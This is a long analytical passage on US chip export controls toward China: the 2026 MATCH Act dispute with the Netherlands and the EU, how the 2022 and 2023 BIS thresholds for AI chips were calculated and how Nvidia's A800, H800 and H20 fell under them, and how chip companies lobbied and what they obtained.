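The MATCH Act would replace much of this bargaining with a deadline. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill's ban on exporting DUV lithography systems to anywhere in China and its special restrictions on five Chinese chip companies. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to their equipment. CNAS (2026) supports the bill, arguing that it would close critical gaps while letting American and allied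 companies keep running their own factories in China.

Its sponsors also make a commercial argument. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office, says that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". The Lam example supports this argument. At least two of the three main gaps were still open five years after negotiations were under way in early 2021.

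Estevez is "not a big fan" of the bill. He argues that officials have to understand their allies' concerns and persuade them, and that a blanket rule "takes away that negotiating capability". The governments share many other interests, so "slamming them" over chips may not produce the best overall result. He also believes that allied governments enforce the rules because they share the concern about China's armed forces. Their enforcement helps because BIS has too few agents to police Dutch and Japanese exporters alone.

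He undercut his own argument in the same interview by saying that some countries were happier for Washington to invoke the foreign direct product rule, because "then they could blame us for why they weren't selling." If the Netherlands was one of them, a compulsory rule would have suited its government.

The strength of the Dutch campaign against the Match Act suggests that the government does not privately want someone to blame. Prime Minister Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill, IO+ reports. Parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress to warn that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) quotes Sjoerdsma as saying,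 "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy."

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that European controls leaked nothing. That claim is hard to test because the dispute is largely about goods and services that those controls permit.

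ASML has far more at stake than it did in 2023. The bill would put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Darroch reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast of the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because it expected the restrictions. These figures roughly indicate how much business the negotiated rules left open, but they overstate the gap between those rules and current American ones, because the bill would tighten the American rules too.

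ASML argues that a forced blockade would speed up China's development of its own equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese summary of trade press reports. However, CSIS traces China's drive for self-reliance to April 2018, when American controls nearly bankrupted the telecoms company ZTE. A senior US official told CSIS that even before October 2022, on a scale of one to ten, "China was already an eleven." Still, Chinese toolmakers need customers as well as government support. Many Chinese factories will prefer to buy from ASML and Tokyo Electron as long as they can, and a complete ban would give those orders to local suppliers. ASML's argument is therefore stronger for the older machines it still sells to China than for the advanced ones China already can't get.

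The Biden administration and the bill's sponsors relied on the same threat, but the bill would give officials less freedom in how they use it. In 2024 the administration could offer an exemption in return for partial concessions. Under the bill, Congress would set the terms in advance, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* expects that this would make the controls "almost immutable". A fixed threat is more credible, and it would also stop a president from trading the controls away in a deal with Beijing. But if an ally offered to stop major repairs and keep routine servicing, American negotiators might no longer be able to accept.

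That loss would matter most if the allies refused to cooperate. Dutch officials know which machines ASML has sold and where they are, and without their help American officials would find it harder to enforce a servicing ban. A short deadline with some room for exemptions would keep more of that help than an automatic penalty, and would put more pressure on the allies than the open-ended talks did.

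As of 8 December 2026, the bill had not become law. Its sponsors introduced it on 2 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aimed to pass by the end of the year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the proposal was too broad and might slip into 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the proposal.

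## Where to draw the line on chips: the 2022 and 2023 thresholds

BIS could restrict Nvidia's chips without Dutch or Japanese agreement, but defining which chips to restrict was technically difficult. An exporter can't apply a ban on "powerful" chips, so BIS had to set numerical limits, and a company that knows the limits can design a chip that falls just below them. Nvidia did this twice. After the October 2022 rule, it sold the A800 and H800 in China, and BIS restricted both a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was still on sale when Biden left office.

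### Two conditions in October 2022

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two conditions at once. The first concerned processing power:

trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation = 4,800 or more

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Longer numbers are more precise but take more work, so a chip usually processes fewer of them each second. Multiplying operations per second by the bit length gives similar results whichever precision a company quotes. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's result varied with the precision, the highest result counted.

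The second condition was that the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, counting both directions and all connections except those to its working memory.

Training a large model depends on both how fast the chips calculate and how fast they communicate. They have to keep exchanging results, so a chip that calculates quickly but communicates slowly spends some of its time waiting. The condition on communication speed also left out gaming chips, which can be very fast but generally lack fast links to other chips.

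The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia's data sheet lists 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and a link of 600 gigabytes per second:

624 × 8 = 4,992

The result is the same at 16 bits (312 × 16) and at 4 bits (1,248 × 4). Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS told exporters to ignore those speeds. The A100 was therefore 4 per cent above the first limit and exactly at the second. BIS almost certainly set the limits with this chip in mind, since the August 2022 letter to Nvidia had used the A100 as its benchmark.

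BIS used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. This made the test simple to apply, but the claimed speeds are theoretical maximums. Nvidia's technical description of the A100 bases its figures on the chip's boost clock, its top running speed, and real training is slower.

### The A800 and the H800

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions. According to CSIS, Nvidia kept the A100's processing power but cut its link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. The new chip, the A800, still scored 4,992, but Nvidia could sell it to ordinary commercial customers in China without a licence.

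The H100 shows the weakness of the test more clearly. Its fastest version performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a score of 15,832, more than three times the limit. Its link runs at 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made the H800 for China with the same processing power for AI work but a slower link. CSIS puts that link at 300 gigabytes per second and other descriptions put it at 400, both well below the limit of 600.

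The rule therefore did not limit the processing power of chips with slow links. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an A100 could legally buy an H800, which had more than three times the A100's processing power.

The supercomputer control still applied to these chips. An A100 can perform 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second. If the A800 matched that, about 5,100 of them in one data centre would reach 100 quadrillion, the threshold at which BIS classed a system as a supercomputer. A supplier that knew its A800s were going into such a system needed a licence.

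Whether the limit applied depended on what the supplier knew. One company pointed out to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a Chinese operator could start below the limit and quietly add machines from other suppliers later. BIS answered that exporters should assess the information they received in the normal course of business. It did not expect them to collect statements from every computer user in China.

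CSIS argues that the 2022 test put too much weight on link speed and that BIS underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. It adds that manufacturers could understate a chip's link speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could raise later. BIS had foreseen the second method, since the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the restricted speed. CSIS cites no case of a buyer doing this, and Nvidia did not need the workaround because an accurately described A800 was legal.

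### Why BIS dropped the link condition

The October 2023 rule removed the link condition. In an official summary that appears in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Commerce Strengthens Oct 7 Semiconductor Rules* (2023), BIS attributed its changes to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. In the rule itself, BIS explained more specifically that it had learned some unrestricted chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones.

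That is plausible on technical grounds. A slower link between chips adds time, but engineers can rearrange the work so the chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. A lack of processing power is harder to work around, because the developer has to buy more chips or wait longer.

BIS also rewrote the measure of processing power and named it total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

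Most of an AI chip's work is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Data sheets conventionally count each of these steps as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. The A100 still scores 4,992. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores.

The new definition settled some confusion. Companies had complained that BIS never defined an "operation". The 2022 rule also took the bit length from the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits. Read literally, the rule could have given the A100 a score of 312 × 32, or 9,984. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. BIS had considered publishing a guide to the old calculation, but decided to simplify the text instead after consulting its technical advisers.

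Without the link condition, the A800 and H800 were both over the limit, at 4,992 and 15,832. Nvidia now needed a licence to sell either chip to China, and applications faced a presumption of denial. According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, the rule also appeared to ban Intel's Gaudi2, which Intel had released in a reduced version for China, and it ended AMD's plans for a Chinese version of its own chips.

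The main limit stayed at 4,800, as Estevez had predicted a year earlier. CSIS describes it as falling to 1,600, but that figure applies only together with a new measure, performance density.

### Performance density

If BIS had kept only the limit of 4,800, Nvidia could have designed a chip with half the A100's circuits and a score of 2,496. A Chinese customer could then have bought two of these chips for every A100 it wanted and had the same processing power.

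Smaller chips are also easier to make. Factories cut chips from a wafer as rectangles called dies, and one defect can ruin a die. Rhodium Group compares the A100 with the much smaller processor in the iPhone 11. About 66 A100 dies fit on a wafer, so 20 random defects would leave 46 good ones, or 70 per cent. A wafer holds 600 of the iPhone dies, so the same 20 defects would leave 97 per cent of them good. A company that split a large AI chip into smaller ones might therefore add little to its manufacturing costs.

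Performance density removes the advantage:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ die area in square millimetres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Density is total processing performance divided by die area in square millimetres. The A100 has a total processing performance of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. A chip with half the performance on half the area would have the same density and still exceed both thresholds. BIS explained that the rule would stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

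The measure still leaves a gap for small chips. A third of an A100 would score 1,664 and need a licence, but a quarter would score 1,248, below the floor of 1,600. A Chinese developer could buy those quarters without a licence, but would need four times as many chips and all the extra connections between them.

BIS also had to prevent companies from lowering a chip's calculated density by adding cheap silicon. The calculation therefore counts only the area of logic dies with "non-planar" transistors, the three-dimensional type that advanced factories make, and excludes older silicon.

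Below the licensing limits, BIS created a band of chips that companies could sell to China after notifying it. A data-centre chip fell into this band in either of two cases:

- a total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a total processing performance of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Once a company notified BIS of a planned sale, BIS had 25 days to review it with the other departments. If BIS objected, the company could not use the exemption and would need a licence. The exemption never covered military customers. Rhodium Group called the band "a grey zone", because BIS could still change the limits after seeing how companies responded.

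Gaming chips needed separate treatment because the link condition no longer exempted them. BIS exempted chips not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if they scored below 4,800, and required notification for gaming chips above that level. This distinction depends partly on how a company advertises its product, and a buyer can still put gaming chips in a server. BIS asked the public how to define the distinction more precisely.

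### How the H20 stayed under the limits

Nvidia quickly designed three new chips for China, according to Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*. The most powerful was the H20. By its widely reported specifications, it performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits on a die the size of the H100's, 814 square millimetres:

296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The table shows how both rules apply to all five chips, on the assumption that the A800 and H800 differ from the A100 and H100 only in their chip-to-chip link.

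| Chip | Total processing performance | Link, gigabytes per second | Die area, mm² | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.04 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 814 | 19.45 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 300 or 400 | 814 | 19.45 | Free | Licence |
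| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.91 | Free, had it existed | Free |

The H20's processing power is 1.3 per cent below the level at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. Its large die was also essential, because a chip with that much processing power needs more than 740 square millimetres of advanced silicon to keep its performance density below 3.2. A cheaper version with the same processing power and a die below that size would have required notification.

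Nvidia stopped 32 points short of 2,400 and could hardly have gone higher. To reach 2,400 without entering the notification band, a chip must have a density below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. That is nearly twice the area of the A100, which is already very large. In practice, 2,400 was the ceiling for a data-centre chip made from a single die.

The H20 kept the H100's full link speed because BIS no longer counted it. Nvidia had previously cut link speed, but this time it cut processing power, which weakened the chip much more. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power and less than half of the A100's, so a developer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100 on paper. The 2023 test was therefore far better than the 2022 one at limiting the power available for training.

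Neither test measured memory. When a language model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of this reading often matters more than the speed of the arithmetic. The H20's memory reportedly delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, while Nvidia's data sheet lists 2,039 for the fastest A100. So although the H20 is weak for training large models, it is considerably better for running them than its score suggests. CSIS argues that controls focused on processing power gave too little weight to memory, and BIS turned to that problem in December 2024.

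### The argument over the A800

Four former officials told The Wire China that officials argued privately for months before October 2023 about how powerful a chip China should be able to buy. One person said that Commerce, under Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the White House and the other three agencies (presumably Defense, Energy and State) rejected the idea.

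By the same account, Raimondo supported other tightening measures, including extending the controls to more countries, so the dispute was about where to set one limit. She could have believed both that the A800 was weak enough to sell to China and that BIS should do more to keep the H100 from getting there through other countries.

Four people confirm that there was a debate, but the description of the proposal comes from only one, who is anonymous. Raimondo did not respond to The Wire China, and the article doesn't give her department's reasons. "Basically equivalent" is also ambiguous. A chip with the A800's processing power and an even slower link would have been a modest concession by Nvidia, while one with slightly less processing power and a full-speed link might have been no concession.

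The final rule offers some indirect support. The A800 exceeded the main limit by 4 per cent and the density limit by 2 per cent, so BIS evidently set the limits to catch it. If the A800 was the chip officials had been arguing about, those limits are consistent with Commerce having lost. But the A100 has the same score and density, and officials had wanted to restrict it since 2022, so the limits would probably have been similar without any dispute.

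The rule also contains an odd mistake. When asked to clarify how companies should calculate link speed, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised definition. But the definition, which is what binds exporters, contains no link-speed parameter. The reply may come from an earlier draft that kept the link test, under which the A800 would have remained legal. That would fit the account of a late argument over this chip, but it could also be a drafting error in a document of several hundred pages.

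BIS acknowledged one drawback of a stricter limit. In reply to a comment about Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials, it wrote that the controls might give Chinese companies a chance to fill gaps in the market. It said it had targeted products that China needed but did not make itself, and it asked the public for information on what Chinese companies could now produce.

In the same package of rules, BIS also added two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, to the Entity List and applied the foreign direct product rule to them. Rhodium Group points out that both would still need a leading foreign foundry such as TSMC to make their most advanced designs, and that the listing put their access to one at risk. Without the listing, they could have taken Nvidia's customers after the A800 ban while still using the same foundry as Nvidia.

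### Subsidiaries abroad and other countries

The 2022 chip controls depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips and install them in a data centre outside China. BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were doing this.

The October 2023 rule closed that route by requiring a licence to export a restricted chip anywhere in the world if the customer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For example, exporters now needed a licence to sell an H100 to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore, just as they did to sell one to the parent.

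BIS also required licences for shipments to 43 other countries, by CSIS's count, because it feared that buyers there would pass the chips on to China. They included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which wanted to build large data centres. Unlike with China, BIS applied a presumption of approval to most of these countries, so a local company could generally expect to get its chips. The licence requirement mainly let officials see who was buying and stop suspicious orders.

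Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres owned by foreign companies. A commenter on the first rule had warned BIS about this. BIS shared the concern but only asked for further comments, including on whether cloud companies should have to verify their customers' identities.

These changes required an exporter to find out who ultimately owned its customer as well as where the chip was going. Small companies might struggle with this, and one commenter had already complained that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS rejected that criticism but added a list of warning signs for exporters to look for.

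### Raimondo's warning and the H20

On 2 December 2023, less than seven weeks after BIS released the rule, Raimondo spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. "We cannot let China get these chips. Period," she said. Martin reports that she singled out Nvidia for designing chips specifically for China. If a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit and the chip still enabled China "to do AI", she warned, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

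She acknowledged that some chip executives in the audience were "a little cranky" about their lost revenue, but said national security mattered more. She also asked Congress for more money for BIS, comparing its $200 million budget to the cost of a few fighter jets.

The speech doesn't disprove the account of her position earlier that year, because a cabinet secretary who has lost an internal argument normally defends the result in public. But the speech does make it harder to explain why the H20 remained on sale, since Nvidia had already designed the chip when she spoke.

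The H20 was below every limit in the October 2023 rule, including the lowest one for notification, so Nvidia could sell it to a commercial customer in China without telling BIS. BIS could have stopped the sales at once with another letter like the one it sent Nvidia in August 2022, but it had not done so when Biden left office on 20 January 2025. The Trump administration banned H20 sales later that year, then reversed the ban.

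BIS may have held back because it had designed the rule's limits to keep China from getting chips for training the most advanced models, and the H20 was poor at that. The rule was arguably supposed to let Nvidia keep selling chips like the H20, which was much weaker than the ones BIS cared about most. Raimondo's threat also applied only to redesigned chips that enabled China to do AI, and officials could disagree about whether the H20 did.

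Banning the H20 would also have reopened a difficult argument over the limits, which the departments had spent months settling and the White House had overruled Commerce to get. Officials would have had to lower those limits or add a measure of memory speed, and either change could have affected many other products.

The case for restricting the H20 grew stronger during 2024, as developers began using more computing power to run models, not just to train them. By then BIS was working on memory chips, chipmaking equipment and a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The December 2024 rule restricted sales of the fast memory used in AI chips but not of the H20, which came with that memory already attached. These reasons are inferences from the rules and their timing. None of the officials involved in the 2023 dispute told The Wire China why the promised next-day control never came.

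## What chip companies argued and what they obtained

Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit each round of limits and lobbied against the limits. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA also lobbied, but stricter allied controls would help them because they compete with Japanese and Dutch companies. Nvidia had no foreign competitor with comparable AI chips when the controls began, so it had little to gain from allied controls and a lot to gain from looser limits.

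Companies and allied governments began calling the White House almost as soon as BIS released the October 2022 rule. Sullivan spoke directly with the leaders of many companies, two people told The Wire China. In public the industry was restrained. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members account for 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, said that day that it understood the goal of protecting national security. It asked the government only to apply the rules "in a targeted way" and to work with allies (*SIA Statement on New Export Controls*, 2022). Biden had just signed the CHIPS Act subsidies into law, so it was an awkward time for the industry to oppose his administration publicly.

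### The toolmakers and their foreign rivals

The toolmakers told officials that American restrictions were hurting their ability to compete with foreign companies. According to The Wire China, they hired the firm of Bruce Mehlman, a lobbyist whose brother once chaired the Republican National Committee, and sent many letters to members of Congress and federal agencies.

Mehlman had been an assistant secretary at the Commerce Department. Mehlman Consulting's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) names the client as the Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council, which shares the firm's address and receives money from all three toolmakers. A second lobbyist on the account had worked for Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and for a House trade subcommittee. The registration took effect on 1 April 2024, so it documents lobbying over the third round of controls rather than the first two. A separate group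 lobbied Congress, Commerce and the White House on export controls, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Coalition of Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers*. Its lobbyists included Clete Willems, a former aide in the Trump White House.

The Semiconductor Industry Association made the toolmakers' argument most fully in *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR*, filed on 13 January 2023. Like Rasser and Wolf, it warned that foreign companies would take the lost sales, making the rule "both ineffective and counterproductive" unless close allies soon imposed similar controls. It added that the foreign companies would spend the income on research.

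The association especially wanted the allies to copy the control on US persons. It pointed out that Dutch and Japanese law already let those governments require their citizens to get a licence for a particular activity. If the allies refused, it wanted BIS to let Americans supply civilian customers in China with anything those customers could easily get elsewhere.

It also said that many foreign companies could not work out whether the rules covered their products, so they avoided American parts altogether, even where the rules did not apply. Sales figures would not show the resulting losses separately, and the companies had little reason to announce what they were doing. The association thought these losses might far exceed the direct ones, but it estimated neither.

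A year later, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) said that American companies "remain severely disadvantaged" because the allies had not copied the American controls on buyers and uses. It also said that the limits on servicing were leading even factories that made older chips to replace American machines with Chinese ones.

The association also argued that restricting older machines would give Chinese toolmakers a large protected market, whose revenue could fund the research they need to catch up. If Washington restricted only the most advanced machines, a Chinese toolmaker that copied them would have few potential customers and would have to keep catching up as the machines improved.

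As evidence, the association cited a Reuters report that Chinese manufacturers had won 47 per cent of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders between January and August 2023. That figure means little without a comparable one from before the controls. According to a briefing paper from House Science Committee Democrats, Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market rose from a negligible level to more than 10 per cent between 2019 and 2024, so the rise began well before the October 2022 rule. The paper also mentions more than $40 billion in Chinese subsidies. The controls probably gave these companies more customers, but they were not the only cause of the companies' growth.

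### The July 2023 visit

By the summer of 2023 the administration was preparing to tighten the rules. Leonard and King (2023), in *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China*, reported on 15 July that the new measures were due "in the coming weeks". The chip companies did not expect to stop all of them, but hoped to persuade the White House that new controls would hinder its efforts to improve relations with Beijing.

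Pat Gelsinger of Intel, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm met senior officials in Washington on 17 July. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm Talk With US Officials About China Market* names Raimondo, Sullivan and Lael Brainard, director of the White House National Economic Council. Bloomberg's *Chip CEOs Urge US to Study Impact of China Curbs* (2023), citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that Secretary of State Antony Blinken also took part.

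The executives asked the administration to study the effects of the existing controls and pause before adding more. Gelsinger said that further restrictions on Intel would endanger Biden's plan to bring chipmaking back to the United States, because without Chinese orders Intel would have much less need for the factories it was planning in Ohio. Huang said that limiting Nvidia's sales had only made alternatives to its chips more popular. The executives also argued that Chinese customers were making up for the banned products by buying more of the permitted ones, and that good software more than compensated for any remaining hardware weakness.

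These claims are hard to reconcile. If software made up for weaker chips, Chinese developers would have had little reason to want the banned ones, and Nvidia would have lost few sales. Buying and running more chips also takes money and electricity, which burdens even a developer that keeps up. Huang's point about alternatives is more plausible, because a customer who expects further bans has a reason to look for another supplier even while Nvidia's chips are better.

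The companies' sales figures also overstated how much revenue the controls threatened. Qualcomm got more than 60 per cent of its revenue from China, Intel about a quarter and Nvidia about a fifth, for a total of more than $50 billion a year. But Qualcomm mainly sold smartphone parts there, and the October 2022 rule restricted AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Gelsinger publicly warned that week of losing "20% or 30%" of the market, but a loss that large would have required far broader controls than any BIS had issued.

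Officials made no commitments at the meetings. Sullivan responded publicly on 21 July at the Aspen Security Forum in Colorado. He agreed that the controls should be narrow and said they already were, since most sales of American-designed chips to China had "continued unabated". He said more restrictions might follow, but only "in deep consultation with our private sector".

On the day of the visit, the industry also became more openly critical. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) criticised "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral restrictions" and urged both governments to ease tensions. It asked Washington to consult industry and experts more extensively before imposing further restrictions. That October, a New York Times article, reprinted by Communications Today as *Big chipmakers are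 lobbying to protect their China business*, reported that Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm had pressed the association to issue the statement. No member objected at the time, but several later said the statement had made them uneasy, given the administration's support for the CHIPS Act.

### Think tanks and a three-month delay

The companies also lobbied people outside government. That summer Huang met the leaders of two Washington think tanks, CSIS and the Atlantic Council. All three chief executives spoke to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who supported the controls and funded his own think tank.

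The contacts with CSIS caused alarm because its analyst Gregory Allen supported the chip controls. Four people said there was talk in Washington that Nvidia had questioned his research while discussing a donation with the centre's fundraisers. Matheny was among those who called CSIS to say they feared Nvidia was trying to sideline Allen. John Hamre, the head of CSIS, assured them that companies could not influence such decisions. Allen said that Hamre had "absolutely no intention to fire me". Nvidia denied taking issue with Allen's work, and it eventually gave CSIS $65,000, less than 1 per cent of the centre's annual donations. The episode shows that some supporters of the controls distrusted Nvidia, but it is not evidence that the company tried to have Allen removed.

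Two people familiar with the rulemaking told The New York Times that the companies' campaign had helped to delay the new restrictions and shorten the list of possible changes. The timing is consistent with a delay. BIS released the rules on 17 October, three months after the visit, and Nvidia could keep selling the A800 and H800 in China during those months. But the effort to improve relations with Beijing could also have slowed the rules, and a Commerce spokesperson said that officials chose the timing for "maximum impact". Neither of the newspaper's two sources named a measure that officials had dropped, and BIS imposed the ban that the companies had most feared, on Nvidia's China chips.

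### What the association asked for and what BIS changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule. A year later, it responded to them on 78 topics in the chip rule and another 63 in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS doesn't name the commenters, and several companies often asked for the same thing, so a change that matches the association's request doesn't prove that the association caused it.

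| The association's request, January 2023 | The October 2023 rules |
|---|---|
| Persuade allies to copy the control on US persons, or license sales that foreign companies can replace | BIS eased the control for Americans working for companies from the US and close allies, and agreed to consider in licensing whether a buyer could replace an item |
| Publish major rules as proposals first | Refused: BIS issued two more interim final rules |
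| Delay the start so that companies can prepare | 30 days for most provisions |
| List the Chinese factories that count as advanced | Not among the changes that BIS announced |
| Say whether the technical limits will rise over time | The main limit on chips stayed at 4,800 |
| Exempt equipment and parts made in China for American companies | A temporary licence for American and allied toolmakers, to give them time to find other suppliers |
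| Publish fuller data on licence decisions | BIS promised accuracy but said the law requires it to keep much of this confidential |

BIS made its largest concessions where the first rule had hurt American companies without hurting China much. The clearest example is the change to the control on US persons. If an American left a job at a Dutch company and a Dutch colleague took over the work, China lost nothing, so BIS could ease the control with little harm to its purpose.

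BIS also accepted technical corrections. One commenter said the 2022 rule covered some tungsten deposition machines that factories had used for more than 20 years to make much older types of chips. BIS rewrote the entry to describe the advanced machines more precisely. Another commenter said the rule restricted machines that plate wafers with cobalt using an electric current but missed those that do it without one, and BIS added them. This addition made the controls stricter, which would suit a company whose own machines were already on the list.

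The association had written that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its technical advisers too little time before the first rule and that asking industry earlier would have prevented many mistakes. BIS agreed that consultation reduces unintended consequences but refused to consult earlier, again citing the risk of stockpiling. It also rejected the claim that it had abandoned an old practice of proposing rules first, because it had issued most of its earlier rules without doing so.

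Foreign chipmakers with factories in China also did fairly well. BIS had reportedly given four of these factories private one-year licences in 2022, and the association wanted a public licence lasting at least two years because the companies plan more than a year ahead. On 16 October 2023, the day before BIS released the new rules, Lim (2023) reported in *How TSMC and other firms making the most advanced semiconductors* that TSMC and others were getting a reprieve. But in August 2025 the Trump administration decided to require individual licences for shipments to the Chinese plants of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix, and it applied a similar restriction to TSMC.

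The industry's largest request was that BIS stop adding controls, but the October 2023 rules covered more machines, chips and countries. They also extended US law to certain lithography machines made abroad with any controlled American content, instead of the usual 25 per cent threshold. That put more pressure on ASML but did little to help Applied Materials or Lam, because ASML doesn't make the etching and deposition machines they sell.

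The association did get a new way to raise its complaints. In November 2023, Raimondo announced that she was reviving an advisory committee on export controls so that officials could hear from industry. The association welcomed the committee and again asked to see rules in draft.

### Did the companies lose sales?

Chip companies argued that if they lost their Chinese revenue, they would spend less on research and their foreign rivals would catch up. They spend an unusually large share of their income on research, and according to the association, China provided 36 per cent of American chip companies' revenue in 2021. In a December 2023 study of the industry, BIS acknowledged that export controls may reduce the money available for research.

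Nvidia's results do not fit the prediction that the controls would leave less money for research. The Wire China found that Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent. Its total revenue must therefore have grown nearly fivefold, which gave it far more money for research in 2024 than before the controls.

Nvidia may still have earned less than it could have. If China had provided 21 per cent of its revenue in 2024 and sales elsewhere had been the same, its total revenue would have been about 10 per cent higher. This is only a rough guide to the effect of the controls. Chinese demand for the best chips might have grown faster than demand elsewhere, which would make the loss larger. But if Nvidia was already selling every chip that TSMC could make for it, sales to China would have replaced other sales.

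Chinese factories also bought much more equipment, and did so legally. They spent $38 billion in 2024 with the five largest toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, according to Reuters figures cited by PYMNTS. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and nearly 39 per cent of the five companies' combined sales.

The combined total doesn't show how American companies fared against their rivals. According to the Reuters story *China Evaded Restrictions to Buy $38 Billion in Advanced Chipmaking Gear*, a House committee found that inconsistent national rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply. So the American toolmakers could be right that they were losing business to competitors even while the overall market grew.

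The American toolmakers still had a great deal of Chinese business. The New York Times' *How U.S. Firms Battled a Government Crackdown to Keep Tech Sales* reports that in 2024, when they tried to keep three customers linked to Huawei, they told officials that those three alone had already brought in $6 billion. A clear fall in Chinese business came only later. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Applied Materials' revenue from China had dropped by 25 per cent and that the controls "may be starting to bite". It wrote that record revenues had until then made the industry's warnings unconvincing.

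### How Sullivan and Estevez answer Nvidia

Sullivan uses Nvidia's growth to dismiss its warnings. He told The Verge that the company was worth less than $400 billion when it objected to the first controls in 2022, and several trillion three years later. He said demand outside China was strong enough for both Nvidia and the toolmakers to keep growing without Chinese sales. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls would leave Nvidia short of research money, but a weaker one for the toolmakers, who relied on China for a much larger share of their sales.

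Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, so Nvidia could lose some of its biggest customers at home and might want the Chinese market in future. "I see that logic," Sullivan said, but he doubts that selling to China would solve the problem and thinks it would harm the United States either way.

When asked about lost revenue, Estevez quoted Raimondo's line "Democracy is good for business", which doesn't address research budgets. He told The Wire China that he had not extended the Entity List to every company majority-owned by a listed one because some of those companies were harmless, and losing the revenue from sales to them could itself damage national security. He therefore accepted the industry's reasoning for sales to harmless customers, but not for sales of advanced AI chips.

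Nvidia also argued that a ban would create competitors. Tim Teter, its general counsel, warned of "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors", and a spokesperson said in 2025 that the controls had "enriched Huawei". Sullivan and Estevez reply that Beijing had decided to replace American chips long before 2022. Estevez adds that Chinese companies had still not matched the best American chips or foreign equipment by 2026. He also sees little benefit in Chinese developers using American chips if they run Chinese models on them.

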